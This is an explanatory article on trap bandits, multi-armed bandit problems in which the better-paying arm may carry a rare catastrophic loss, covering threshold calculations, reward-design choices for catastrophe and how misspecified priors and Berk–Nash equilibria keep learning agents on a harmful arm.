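# Trap bandits: how a wrong prior keeps an agent pulling an arm that causes catastrophe

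## What a trap bandit is and how to set one up

A trap bandit is a repeated choice between two options, in which the option that usually gives the larger reward may also carry a small chance of a catastrophic loss. The agent picks one option per round and receives a reward. In some worlds, the option with the larger usual reward has no such risk and is the better choice. In others, it brings a loss a thousand times the size of an ordinary reward about once in a hundred tries, so the agent should avoid it. The agent does not know at the start which kind of world it is in, and a run of ordinary rewards looks much the same in both.

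The problem is interesting because a standard and otherwise sensible way of learning fails in it. An agent that begins nearly sure that the world is safe will choose the option with the higher reward, and each round without a loss makes it more sure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use the name "trap bandit" in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, where they compare several kinds of learning agent on the problem.

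### Bandits, beliefs and regret

"One-armed bandit" is an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the name of the problem to a story about a gambler who faces a machine with several levers, or arms, and has to find out by playing what each one pays. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the standard form, in which every arm has a fixed distribution of rewards and each pull draws from it independently. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Slivkins also assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which limits the loss from any single mistake.

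A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a list of possible worlds with a probability for each. After every reward, it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each world by the probability of that reward in that world, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new probabilities are the posterior. Suppose one of two arms, A and B, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other does so with probability 0.3, and the agent considers either arm equally likely to be the better one. It pulls A and receives 1. That reward had probability 0.7 if A is the better arm and 0.3 if B is, so the agent now assigns a 70% probability to A being the better arm. A second reward of 1 from A raises this to about 84%.

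An agent also needs a rule for choosing an arm based on its beliefs. A greedy agent chooses the arm with the highest expected immediate reward under its current beliefs and ignores what it might learn from the others. Russo and colleagues illustrate the problem with three arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the agent starts with the worst arm and is rewarded twice, its estimate for that arm is above the 0.5 it assumes for the two it hasn't tried. It keeps pulling that arm, its estimate settles near the true 0.7, and it never discovers that the other arms are better.

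Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, adds some exploration. In each round the agent draws one world at random from its posterior and acts as if that world were the true one, so it pulls each arm with roughly the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. An agent that gives a danger 1% probability will therefore act to avoid it in about one round in a hundred.

The usual yardstick for all such agents is regret. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe it as the performance lost by using a learning policy when the optimal one was there from the outset. Slivkins writes it as

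R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where T is the number of rounds, μ\* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the mean reward of the arm pulled in round t. The formula uses means and not the actual payouts. An agent that pulls a dangerous arm and gets away with it therefore incurs the same regret as one that pulls it and does not.

### The construction and its numbers

Aryal and colleagues begin each run with two random draws. One decides which arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. The other decides whether the world is safe or risky. In a safe world, both arms give only 1 or 0. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm becomes the trap arm, which gives −1000 with probability p, 1 with probability 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The other arm is unchanged. The results of both draws stay fixed for the rest of the run.

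This leaves the agent with four possible worlds. Its risk belief, α, is the total probability it gives to the two risky ones. The experimenters separately choose how often risky worlds occur. When 99% of runs are risky and the agent starts at α = 0.01, its prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives the true world far too little weight. The agent could in principle correct this by learning, because the true world is still one of the four it considers.

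The running example from here on has mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, a loss of 1000, p = 0.01 and 100 rounds. Aryal and colleagues state neither p nor the number of rounds; both figures are an inference from the regret totals in their results table. With these numbers the true mean of the trap arm is

0.7 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.3.

The best arm in a risky world pays 0.3, so each pull of the trap arm adds 0.3 − (−9.3) = 9.6 to the agent's regret.

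| | Safe world | Risky world |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the better-paying arm | 0.7 | −9.3 |
| Mean of the lower-paying arm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Regret per pull of the better-paying arm | 0 | 9.6 |
| Regret per pull of the lower-paying arm | 0.4 | 0 |
| Largest possible regret in 100 rounds | 40 | 960 |

One pull of the trap arm adds as much regret as 24 rounds of needless caution in a safe world, but the agent often sees no sign of this. Each pull has a 0.99 probability of causing no catastrophe, so about 37% of agents that pull the trap arm in all 100 rounds would finish without one (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). They would still have a regret of 960.

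The program should draw −1000, 1 and 0 from a single distribution. If it first samples whether the catastrophe occurs and then gives the remaining 99% of pulls a 0.7 chance of returning 1, the mean shifts to −9.307 and the regret totals no longer exactly match the published ones.

Setting up the bandit also requires choosing p and the size of the loss. Only their product affects the arm's mean reward, and it has to exceed 0.4 for the arm to be a bad choice (with a loss of 1000, p must be above 0.0004). A loss of 100 with p = 0.1 gives the same mean of −9.3 as the running example, and so does a loss of 10,000 with p = 0.001. These two versions have the same regret but pose different learning problems, because 100 pulls are almost certain to produce a catastrophe in the first and have less than a 10% chance of producing one in the second.

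### What the designer has to decide

The most consequential decision in setting up a trap bandit is what happens after a catastrophe. A catastrophe is recoverable if the agent takes a large loss but keeps playing and can change its choice. It is absorbing if the agent can never return to normal operation. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. In the published trap bandit, the catastrophe is recoverable.

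Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, supply a ready-made way to turn it into the absorbing kind. Their agent starts with a budget B, adds each reward to it, and has to stop for good in the first round that leaves the budget at zero or below, which they call the time of ruin. In a drug trial, their motivating case, an ethics committee might set B in advance. In the running example any budget up to 900 makes the first −1000 final, since the agent can earn at most 99 before it. (Their rewards run from −1 to 1, so one would divide everything by 1000.)

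The alternative is a state the agent can't leave. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which the agent earns 1 per round for as long as it takes one action. If it ever takes the other, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a short game, such a state may not be bad enough to make an arm a trap. Suppose the −1000 in the running example were replaced by zero reward in every later round. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always pulled the trap arm would expect about 44, and one that always pulled the other arm would expect 30. The trap arm would then be the better choice, even for an agent that knew exactly how it worked. The two policies break even at a little over 200 rounds, so a designer who wants a real trap has to keep an explicit loss or make the game much longer.

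The designer also decides whether anything warns the agent of the catastrophe. *Trial without Error* (2017) calls a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can still avert it by changing course just before it happens. In its version of the video game Pong, the catastrophe is the paddle getting too near the bottom of the screen, and the agent can still move the paddle up at the last moment. The agent in a trap bandit has no such chance, because every pull carries the same 1% risk whatever came before. A designer can add a warning signal by letting the agent observe an input before each choice, as Liaw and Plaut do. Their agent can also abstain for a guaranteed reward of zero. They assume that similar inputs give similar rewards, so an input far from the familiar ones is itself a reason for caution.

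Aryal and colleagues always put the catastrophe on the arm with the higher reward. This makes the test hard, because learning which arm gives more reward also leads the agent to the trap. If the catastrophe were on the other arm, the agent would stop pulling that arm as soon as it learned that it gave less reward.

The designer also has to decide whether to measure catastrophe on the same scale as reward, for example by counting it as −1000. Belomestny and colleagues describe constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one total while keeping others above set levels. A designer could use that form to cap the expected number of catastrophes without assigning them a reward value. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) leaves out ordinary reward. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent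 tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. The trap arm would score 0.99 per pull and about 0.37 over the whole game, compared with 1 for the other arm, and the difference between their ordinary rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 would not count.

Finally, the designer must decide whether the agent sees the loss. In the published version, it sees −1000 immediately after pulling the trap arm. No safe arm can produce that number, so the agent learns from a single catastrophe that the world is risky and which arm is the trap. Feedback is seldom this clear in richer environments. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a chain of states in which every available action leads one step closer to disaster. The real mistake was the action that led into the chain, possibly long before the disaster, and the paper's method has to assume that feedback identifies that action.

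The problem is worse when the agent doesn't see the loss. If the −1000 falls on somebody else and the agent records a 0, the trap arm appears to return a 1 in 70% of pulls and a 0 in 30%. The better arm in a safe world returns the same rewards at the same rates, so the agent can't tell the two apart however many times it pulls.

### Why the published version is not a trap in the strict sense

In learning theory, the word "trap" has a narrower meaning. Kosoy defines it as a state after which regret must grow at least in proportion to time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory essay, defines it as an action with irrevocable consequences. Its example is a first move that leads either to Heaven, where the loss is as small as possible in every later round, or to Hell, where it is as large as possible.

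By either definition, the trap arm of Aryal and colleagues is not a trap. After a −1000, the next round offers the same two arms with the same odds, and an agent that switches to the arm with the smaller usual reward incurs no further regret. Kosoy remarks that in a multi-armed bandit "all actions are safe", and the essay shows that an agent can learn any class of bandit environments. The agent plays the arm with the best average so far and tries the others more and more rarely, and its average regret goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut explain that when rewards are bounded, as they are here between −1000 and 1, one mistake can cause only a fixed loss, which later play can make up for. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that standard online learning evaluates the agent and the optimal policy on the same states, so an agent is never penalized for having left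 itself with worse options.

These results are about the long run, though, and 100 rounds is a short run. For two arms with rewards between 0 and 1, one of the algorithms in Slivkins's book has an expected regret bound on the order of √(2T log T). If rewards span 1001 units, the bound is 1001 times larger. Even with the unstated constant set to one, the bound at 100 rounds is about 30,000, although no agent's expected regret can exceed 960. The bound drops below the regret of always pulling the trap arm only after about 270,000 rounds.

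So the published problem is a fair model of a system that can survive a very large loss and keep running. Modeling a system that can't requires the absorbing version, where no later action can undo the damage. Kosoy shows, by swapping the two actions in her example, that no algorithm can learn the right choice in this version by trial alone.

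## Calculating when an agent will choose the trap arm

An agent will avoid the better-paying arm without first experiencing a catastrophe if it believes the arm is risky enough. The risk belief needed depends on the payoffs, the number of rounds left and how much the agent loses in a catastrophe. In the running example, it can be as low as 4% or higher than 80%.

### The greedy agent

Call the arms A and B. Let q be the probability the agent gives to A being the better-paying arm, and let α be its risk belief. The better-paying arm has a mean of 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, so the agent expects it to pay

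(1 − α) × 0.7 + α × (−9.3) = 0.7 − 10α.

The other arm pays 0.3 in both worlds. Since the agent may be unsure which arm is which, it weighs the two cases:

value of A = q(0.7 − 10α) + (1 − q) × 0.3

value of B = (1 − q)(0.7 − 10α) + q × 0.3

Subtracting the second from the first gives A's advantage:

(2q − 1)(0.4 − 10α).

The first factor is positive when A is more likely to be the better-paying arm, and the second is positive when α is below 0.04. Below 0.04, then, the agent picks the arm it thinks pays better, and above 0.04 it picks the arm it thinks pays worse. The value of q changes the size of the advantage but never the point at which the preference flips. (The formula treats the two beliefs as independent, which is exact at the start. A reward of 0 is slightly rarer from the trap arm than from the same arm in a safe world, so later on the exact calculation has to use the probabilities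 of all four worlds.)

The general rule is

α\* = g / (L × p),

where g is the reward gap between the arms in a safe world, L is the loss and p is the probability of catastrophe per pull. People who act on weather forecasts use the same ratio: a precaution is worth taking when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Here the precaution costs 0.4 per round and prevents an average loss of 10.

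A tenfold change in either the loss or p moves the threshold tenfold:

| Loss | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |

The top left cell has no threshold because the catastrophe there reduces reward by only 0.1 per pull on average, which is less than the reward gap of 0.4.

A wrong prior causes harm only when it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold, which is 0.04 here. The two priors that Aryal and colleagues give their Bayesian agents, 0.01 and 0.99, are on opposite sides of it. If 99% of worlds are risky, a prior of 0.05 is almost as wrong as 0.01, but a greedy agent with that prior would avoid the better-paying arm as soon as it could tell which arm that was. If the loss were above 4,000, the agent that starts at 0.01 would avoid that arm too.

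None of this applies to Thompson sampling, which acts on the danger with probability α whether the loss is 1,000 or a million.

Economists have studied nearly the same problem. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, model a machine that may be good or bad and that causes a large cost whenever it fails. Their example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery, which Airbus dropped from its A350 in favour of nickel–cadmium after a series of incidents on Boeing's 787. For a user who looks only at immediate costs, the cutoff is

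(s − λ₀h) / ((λ₁ − λ₀)h),

where s is the running cost of the reliable machine, h is the average cost of a breakdown, and λ₁ and λ₀ are the breakdown rates of a bad and a good machine. Setting s = 0.4, h = 1000, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₀ = 0 gives 0.04 again. Their version also covers a "safe" world that isn't perfectly safe. If the better-paying arm caused a catastrophe once in 5,000 pulls even there, the threshold would drop to about 0.02.

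### Planning ahead when the agent survives the catastrophe

Now suppose the agent plans over the whole game. A catastrophe still carries a penalty of 1,000, and the agent still keeps playing afterwards. To keep the calculation short, we assume the agent already knows which arm gives the higher reward and is unsure only whether the world is risky. A single catastrophe proves that it is. The natural plan is therefore to pull the higher-reward arm until the first catastrophe and then switch permanently. The alternative is never to pull it.

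In a safe world, the first plan earns 0.4 more per round, or 40 more over 100 rounds. In a risky world, the expected number of pulls up to and including the first catastrophe is

(1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01 ≈ 63.4.

Each of those pulls costs 9.6 compared with the other arm, for a total of about 609. The plans break even when

40(1 − α) = 609α, so α ≈ 0.06.

Over 10,000 rounds, the gain in a safe world is 4,000. In a risky world, a catastrophe is now almost certain, occurring after 100 pulls on average, and the expected loss is 960. The threshold is 4,000 / 4,960, or about 0.81.

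The difference arises because the agent loses at most 960 by finding out whether the arm is safe, however long the game lasts, while the gain from a safe arm keeps growing. An agent that correctly assigns a 50% chance to a risky world expects a net gain of 1,520 over 10,000 rounds from trying the arm. With about 240,000 rounds, even an agent that correctly puts that chance at 99% would try it. Planning therefore makes the agent more willing to try the arm than the greedy rule does, and an agent that starts at α = 0.01 pulls it under either approach.

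The best number of planned pulls is either none or all of them. A compromise, such as pulling 50 times and then stopping even if nothing has happened, never does better. Each pull added to the plan is worth more than the one before, because in a risky world the agent has probably left the arm by then.

Cutoff rules of this kind are common in bandit problems with one uncertain arm. In an example in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009), the agent should pull the uncertain arm while its belief that the arm is good stays above a cutoff, then switch permanently. A bad arm in that example produces a run of disappointing rewards, which lowers the belief towards the cutoff, whereas pulling a trap arm without a catastrophe raises it (see the next section). *Bandit problems with Levy payoff processes* (2009) considers an agent with an incorrect prior, which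 follows a cutoff rule but switches at the wrong time. In the trap bandit, the agent that starts at 0.01 switches only after the catastrophe.

Keller and Rady also solve the version with no fixed end, in which the agent discounts future costs at a rate r and a good machine never fails. For n users who share their results and minimise their average cost, the cutoff is

(r + nλ₁)s / ((rh + ns)λ₁).

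With one user and a discount rate of 1% per round, the cutoff in the running example is about 0.08. At a rate of 0.01% it is 0.81, in line with the 10,000-round game. The cutoff also rises with the number of users. Ten users at the 1% rate should try the arm at any risk belief up to 0.31, because the other nine learn from one user's catastrophe. Someone who runs many copies of an agent and pools their experience should expect the same effect.

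### When the catastrophe ends the game

A planning agent can afford to learn from a catastrophe only if it can carry on afterwards. Suppose now that it can't: there is no loss of 1,000, but the agent earns 0 in every round after a catastrophe. Compare an agent that always pulls the better-paying arm with one that never does, over 1,000 rounds. In a safe world, the first earns 700. In a risky world it earns 0.7 per round for as long as it lasts, which comes to

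0.7 × (1 − 0.99^1000) / 0.01 ≈ 70.

The second agent earns 300 in either world. The break-even point is

700(1 − α) + 70α = 300, so α ≈ 0.63.

Suppose an agent has a risk belief of 0.6, and that this probability is correct. Of the two policies, it expects a reward of 322 from pulling the trap arm and 300 from pulling the other, so it chooses the trap arm. If the world is risky, 1,000 pulls will almost certainly lead to the absorbing state. The agent therefore accepts about a 60% chance of permanent ruin for 7% more expected reward.

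The agent has made no mistake about the world or in its arithmetic, and a better prior wouldn't help. It gambles because ruin takes away only the reward it would otherwise have collected, which is at most 0.3 per round from the other arm. A longer game doesn't fix this either, because the threshold only falls towards 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, as the number of rounds grows.

An explicit penalty for entering the final state does change the choice. The table shows how high the agent must believe the risk to be before it avoids the higher-reward arm. The two absorbing rows compare always pulling that arm with never pulling it.

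| | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent, loss of 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Planning agent, recoverable loss of 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Absorbing, zero reward afterwards | never avoids it | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Absorbing, zero reward afterwards and a cost of 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A penalty of 1,000 makes a large difference in a short game but much less in a long one, where the agent can earn thousands from a safe arm. Whoever sets the penalty has to scale it to the total reward the agent could earn over the whole game.

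In the survival bandit of Riou and colleagues, ruin stops play, and its only penalty is the loss of later rewards. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds a parameter to the objective that sets how strongly the agent avoids ruin. The designer has to set its value, so the choice is at least visible.

### Why the agent gambles near the end

Comparing constant policies understates the problem, because an agent that can switch arms will choose when to take the risk. Suppose the agent is certain that the world is risky and that a catastrophe means zero reward from then on. Pulling the trap arm now gives it 0.4 more reward than the other arm, with a 1% chance of losing all later reward. It will therefore pull the trap arm whenever it expects less than 0.4 / 0.01 = 40 in reward from the rest of the game.

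In a 1,000-round game, this agent takes the lower-paying arm for 915 rounds and the trap arm for the last 85. It has a 57% chance of a catastrophe in those 85 rounds, and its expected total rises from 300 to about 315. In the last round it has no future rewards to lose, so it would pull the trap arm even if each pull were far more dangerous.

A test that stops early would miss this behaviour. An explicit penalty above 40 prevents it when the agent is certain of the risk, but an agent with risk belief α needs a penalty above 40/α. This is the same as the greedy rule, because a planning agent and a greedy one face the same decision in the last round.

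Even without a fixed end, an agent that discounts future reward by more than about 0.74% per round always prefers the trap arm in this example, including when it is certain of the danger. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a related result for control problems: a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy a safe one. The penalty needed depends on the discount rate and on how long failure can take to occur, and it can be extremely large for an agent that discounts the future heavily.

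Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula for the penalty. Their agent receives −C in every round after a disaster, and it avoids every action that leads there if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest number of steps between the point of no return and the disaster. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 when disaster follows within 10 steps and about 193 when it can take 50. The formula assumes that a fatal action always kills. If a trap arm kills only once in a hundred pulls, C must be larger.

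### Zero is also a price

If a designer doesn't set a value for the final state, it usually defaults to zero. Whether zero is bad depends on the other rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an idealised agent that knows its environment, and models the agent's death as an absorbing state with a reward of 0. The agent avoids certain death if ordinary rewards are positive, but seeks death if they are negative, because 0 is then the highest reward available.

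If we subtract 1 from every ordinary reward in the running example but leave the final state at 0, then over 1,000 rounds in a risky world the lower-paying arm yields −700 and the trap arm about −29. The agent now pulls the trap arm to reach the catastrophe. In the recoverable bandit, subtracting 1 from every outcome doesn't affect the agent's choice, because only the difference between the arms matters.

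Designers use negative rewards, often a small one per step to make an agent hurry. In an example from *ROSARL* (2023), each step gives a reward of -1, and so does entering the unsafe state. The best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state, because that stops the negative rewards. The agent heads for its proper goal only once the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

### Doing the calculation for a real decision

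For a real system, someone has to supply these inputs:

- the extra benefit of the risky option each time it is used
- the chance of catastrophe per use, if the option is dangerous
- the cost of a catastrophe, including everything that follows it
- the number of uses ahead, and how much later ones count
- whether operation can continue after a catastrophe, and whether anyone would notice it
- the current probability that the option is dangerous at all, to compare with the threshold

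In the greedy rule, a tenfold error in estimating the benefit, the chance of catastrophe or the harm it would do moves the threshold tenfold. The quantity people know least about therefore matters most in practice. Ordinary operation reveals the benefit fairly quickly. The chance of catastrophe is much harder to estimate, since showing that a rare event is rare takes a great many trials. The harm from a final catastrophe can't be measured by running the system at all, and reasonable people's estimates of it may differ by orders of magnitude.

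Two economic models of whether to develop advanced AI show how much this can change the answer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction, and sets the value of being dead at zero. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so starting the AI is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 10% / 6, or 1.7%. At a 2% risk, the best choice in the model is to stop the AI at once. At 1%, with logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the same 1% risk justifies only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures made up, but they illustrate how strongly the result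 depends on the level of risk and on how people value wealth.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts by comparing the roughly 40 years that people alive today have left on average with the roughly 1,400 they could have with the medicine superintelligence might bring. On these figures, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy if the risk of everyone dying is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

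In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to the paper, Häggström singles out its exclusive focus on people alive today, a restriction that Bostrom states openly. The high acceptable risk depends mostly on this restriction. If we also count future generations, at 100,000 years of life for each person now living, and assume that those lives happen unless the launch goes wrong, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 1.3%, even with the same estimates of the technology's danger.

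Nobody can measure the loss from the catastrophe, so it helps to calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the 1,000-round absorbing game, the loss must exceed about 39,400 before an agent with a risk belief of 0.01 prefers never pulling the trap arm to always pulling it. That is about 130 times the total reward expected from pulling the lower-reward arm for the whole game.

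## How a wrong prior keeps the agent on the arm

An agent with a risk belief of 0.01 is below the greedy threshold of 0.04, so it pulls the higher-reward arm. A single catastrophe corrects the agent if it merely gives the risky world too little weight, but if its model excludes the possibility of the loss, it may keep pulling the arm forever. A prior can also overstate the danger so much that the agent never tries a good arm and so never finds out that it was wrong.

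### Too little weight on the danger

The agent's beliefs are easiest to follow as odds, meaning the probability of a risky world divided by the probability of a safe one. At α = 0.01 the odds are 1 to 99. After each pull of the better-paying arm, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the number in the last column below. (The agent needs a few pulls to learn which arm pays better. From here on we assume that it knows.)

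| Reward | Probability in a risky world | Probability in a safe world | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.967 |
| −1000 | 0.01 | 0 | infinity (α becomes 1) |

A reward of 1 is equally likely in both worlds, so it gives the agent no evidence about the danger. A reward of 0 is slightly less likely in a risky world, so each 0 multiplies the odds that the world is risky by 0.967. About 29 of 100 quiet pulls return 0, which multiplies the odds by 0.967^29, or about 0.37. The agent's belief that the world is risky therefore drops from 1% to just under 0.4%.

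The agent reasons correctly from a wrong prior. A pull without a catastrophe is evidence that the arm is safe, but the evidence is very weak, and it takes 69 such pulls to halve the odds that the arm is a trap.

A greedy agent makes the same choice at a risk belief of 0.4% as at 1%, so the drop doesn't change its behaviour directly. But the drop makes a later warning less likely to move the agent off the arm. Suppose an inspector's report is five times as likely in a risky world as in a safe one. At the start, the report would raise the risk belief from 1% to 4.8%, and the agent would leave the arm. After 20 quiet pulls, the same report raises it to just under 4%, and the agent stays.

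If the agent's starting belief that the arm is a trap is above zero, a single catastrophe is enough to make it leave the arm. An agent that starts at one in a billion leaves on the same pull as one that starts at 1%, and has the same expected regret, at most 960. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, note that over a very long horizon a vanishingly small weight on the truth, a "grain of truth", is enough for a Bayesian agent. They add that we can infer little from this about short problems, where the agent has no time to recover.

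The size of the error starts to matter when the loss is ambiguous. In the variant where the better-paying arm causes a catastrophe once in 5,000 pulls even in a safe world, the greedy threshold is about 0.02. A catastrophe there multiplies the odds of a trap by 50 but doesn't prove that the arm is one. An agent with a prior of 1% still leaves after the first catastrophe. With a prior of 0.1%, it leaves if the catastrophe comes early, but after more than about 90 quiet pulls it is too confident that the arm is safe and keeps pulling. With a prior of 0.01%, even a catastrophe on the first pull wouldn't make it leave.

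Thompson sampling barely helps. It avoids the trap arm only in the few rounds when it samples a risky world, and those rounds become rarer as quiet pulls lower the agent's belief that the world is risky. Over a quiet run of 100 rounds, the agent skips the trap arm about 0.6 times on average, which reduces the 960 units of regret by about 6. Aryal and colleagues also find only a slight improvement in their simulations.

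The agent also learns nothing about the danger from the skipped rounds. Thompson sampling works well when an agent has neglected an arm and needs data from it, but here the neglected arm gives the same reward in both worlds. All the evidence comes from the arm the agent is already pulling, and the only strong evidence is the catastrophe.

### No room for the loss in the model

An agent that gives the risky worlds a probability of exactly zero can't learn from a catastrophe. Every world it considers possible assigns zero probability to a reward of −1000, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. The programmer has to decide what happens next. In their proofs, Simchowitz and colleagues allow any posterior after such an observation and suggest going back to the prior. An agent that goes back to its prior would forget each catastrophe and keep pulling the arm.

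The same fault is harder to notice when a learner stores every reward other than 1 as 0, including −1000. One line of code that clips rewards to the range from 0 to 1 can cause this. A loss a thousand times larger would also be stored as 0, so it would not change the learner's behaviour. Suppose the learner estimates each arm's success rate by counting, starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 100 pulls of the trap arm with 70 successes, its estimate is 71/102, or 0.696. After 10,000 pulls, the estimate is very close to 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.005. By then the learner has caused about 100 catastrophes and has a regret of 96,000, or 9.6 per pull, but its confidence that the trap arm is better has increased.

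A learner can also keep pulling the trap arm even when it records every loss in full. Suppose it considers two descriptions of the arm, both wrong. In one, catastrophes are very rare. The other has the correct catastrophe rate but underestimates how often the arm gives a reward.

| | Pays 1 | Pays 0 | Pays −1000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | −9.3 |
| Freak-accident model | 0.70 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
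| Bad-arm model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | −9.5 |

A typical 100 pulls gives 70 ones, 29 zeros and one catastrophe. The catastrophe favours the bad-arm model by a factor of 100. But each 1 favours the freak-accident model by a factor of 1.4, and together the 70 ones outweigh the catastrophe and the zeros. Overall, the odds shift by a factor of about 110 towards the freak-accident model, under which the trap arm has a mean of 0.6 and is well worth pulling.

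The reason is that Bayes' rule rewards a model for predicting frequencies, and the cost of an outcome plays no part in it. The usual measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / m(y)],

where p(y) is the true probability of outcome y, m(y) is the model's, and the sum runs over all outcomes. It comes to 0.036 for the freak-accident model and 0.083 for the bad-arm model. With enough data from a fixed source, a Bayesian learner's beliefs settle on the models with the smallest K, a result that goes back to Berk in 1966.

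### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In a bandit the source of the data isn't fixed, because the agent's choice of arm determines what it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point that takes this into account. A strategy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- the strategy is the best one given that belief
- the belief puts weight only on the models with the smallest misfit, where the misfit counts only the data that the strategy itself produces.

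In the example above, pulling the trap arm meets both conditions. The results of the pulls favour the freak-accident model, and under that model the arm is the best choice. Avoiding the trap arm is an equilibrium too. If both models predict the same rewards for the other arm, pulling it can't show which model is right, so an agent that believes the bad-arm model never sees evidence that would change its mind.

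Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the idea with an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Performances vary by chance, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor does. An instructor who doesn't know about this regression to the mean concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it, so he criticises too much. Teaching more students strengthens this belief.

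They prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one such equilibrium, and that if the behaviour of learning agents converges, it converges to one of these equilibria. Agents need not reach a given equilibrium, but for some starting beliefs they will if they are allowed to make small optimisation mistakes that die out over time.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, call an equilibrium uniformly strict if its action is the only best choice under every belief that puts all its weight on the best-fitting models. The paper shows that these are exactly the equilibria that hold an agent with probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided its initial beliefs are close enough to the best-fitting models. Pulling the trap arm is uniformly strict because only one model fits best, and the arm is clearly the better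 choice under that model.

The example illustrates the condition about starting close enough. A greedy agent pulls the trap arm only if it assigns the freak-accident model a probability above about 97%. Suppose it starts at 99%. If the first catastrophe comes within about 37 pulls, which has a 31% chance, the agent's belief falls below that threshold and it leaves the arm for good. If the catastrophe comes later, the agent has usually received enough rewards of 1 that its belief stays above the threshold and it keeps pulling. Unlike in the original trap bandit, pulls without a catastrophe can determine whether a later catastrophe has any effect on what the agent does.

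The stability result holds however patient the agent is. A patient agent values information, but experimenting is worthwhile to it only if it thinks it has something left to learn, and an agent nearly sure of the freak-accident model doesn't think it does.

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) analyzes a bandit in which the agent knows one arm's payoff and believes the other arm's mean reward is one of two values, high or low. The true mean is neither. Rewards have normally distributed noise, so no single reward can settle which value is right. If the true mean is closer to the low value, the agent is certain to leave the uncertain arm eventually. If it is closer to the high value, the agent may keep pulling that arm forever.

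This condition doesn't depend on the other arm's mean reward. In the running example, the agent thinks the uncertain arm's mean reward is either 0.7 or −9.3, and the midpoint is −4.3. If the true mean is −4, the agent can stay on the arm forever, losing 4.3 per round compared with the other arm, because −4 is slightly closer to 0.7 than to −9.3. Adding a third, intermediate possibility could be enough to make the agent stop pulling the arm. That possibility needn't be true, as long as it fits the observed rewards well enough and its mean is low enough to make the agent switch.

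Both lines of work exclude an agent whose models all give the catastrophe zero probability. Esponda and Pouzo do so by assumption, because an equilibrium might otherwise not exist. The learner that stores −1000 as 0 avoids this problem because its stored data contain nothing that has zero probability under its model. In fact, the model fits those data perfectly. The learner is wrong about the actual loss behind a stored 0, which it can't learn from the stored data.

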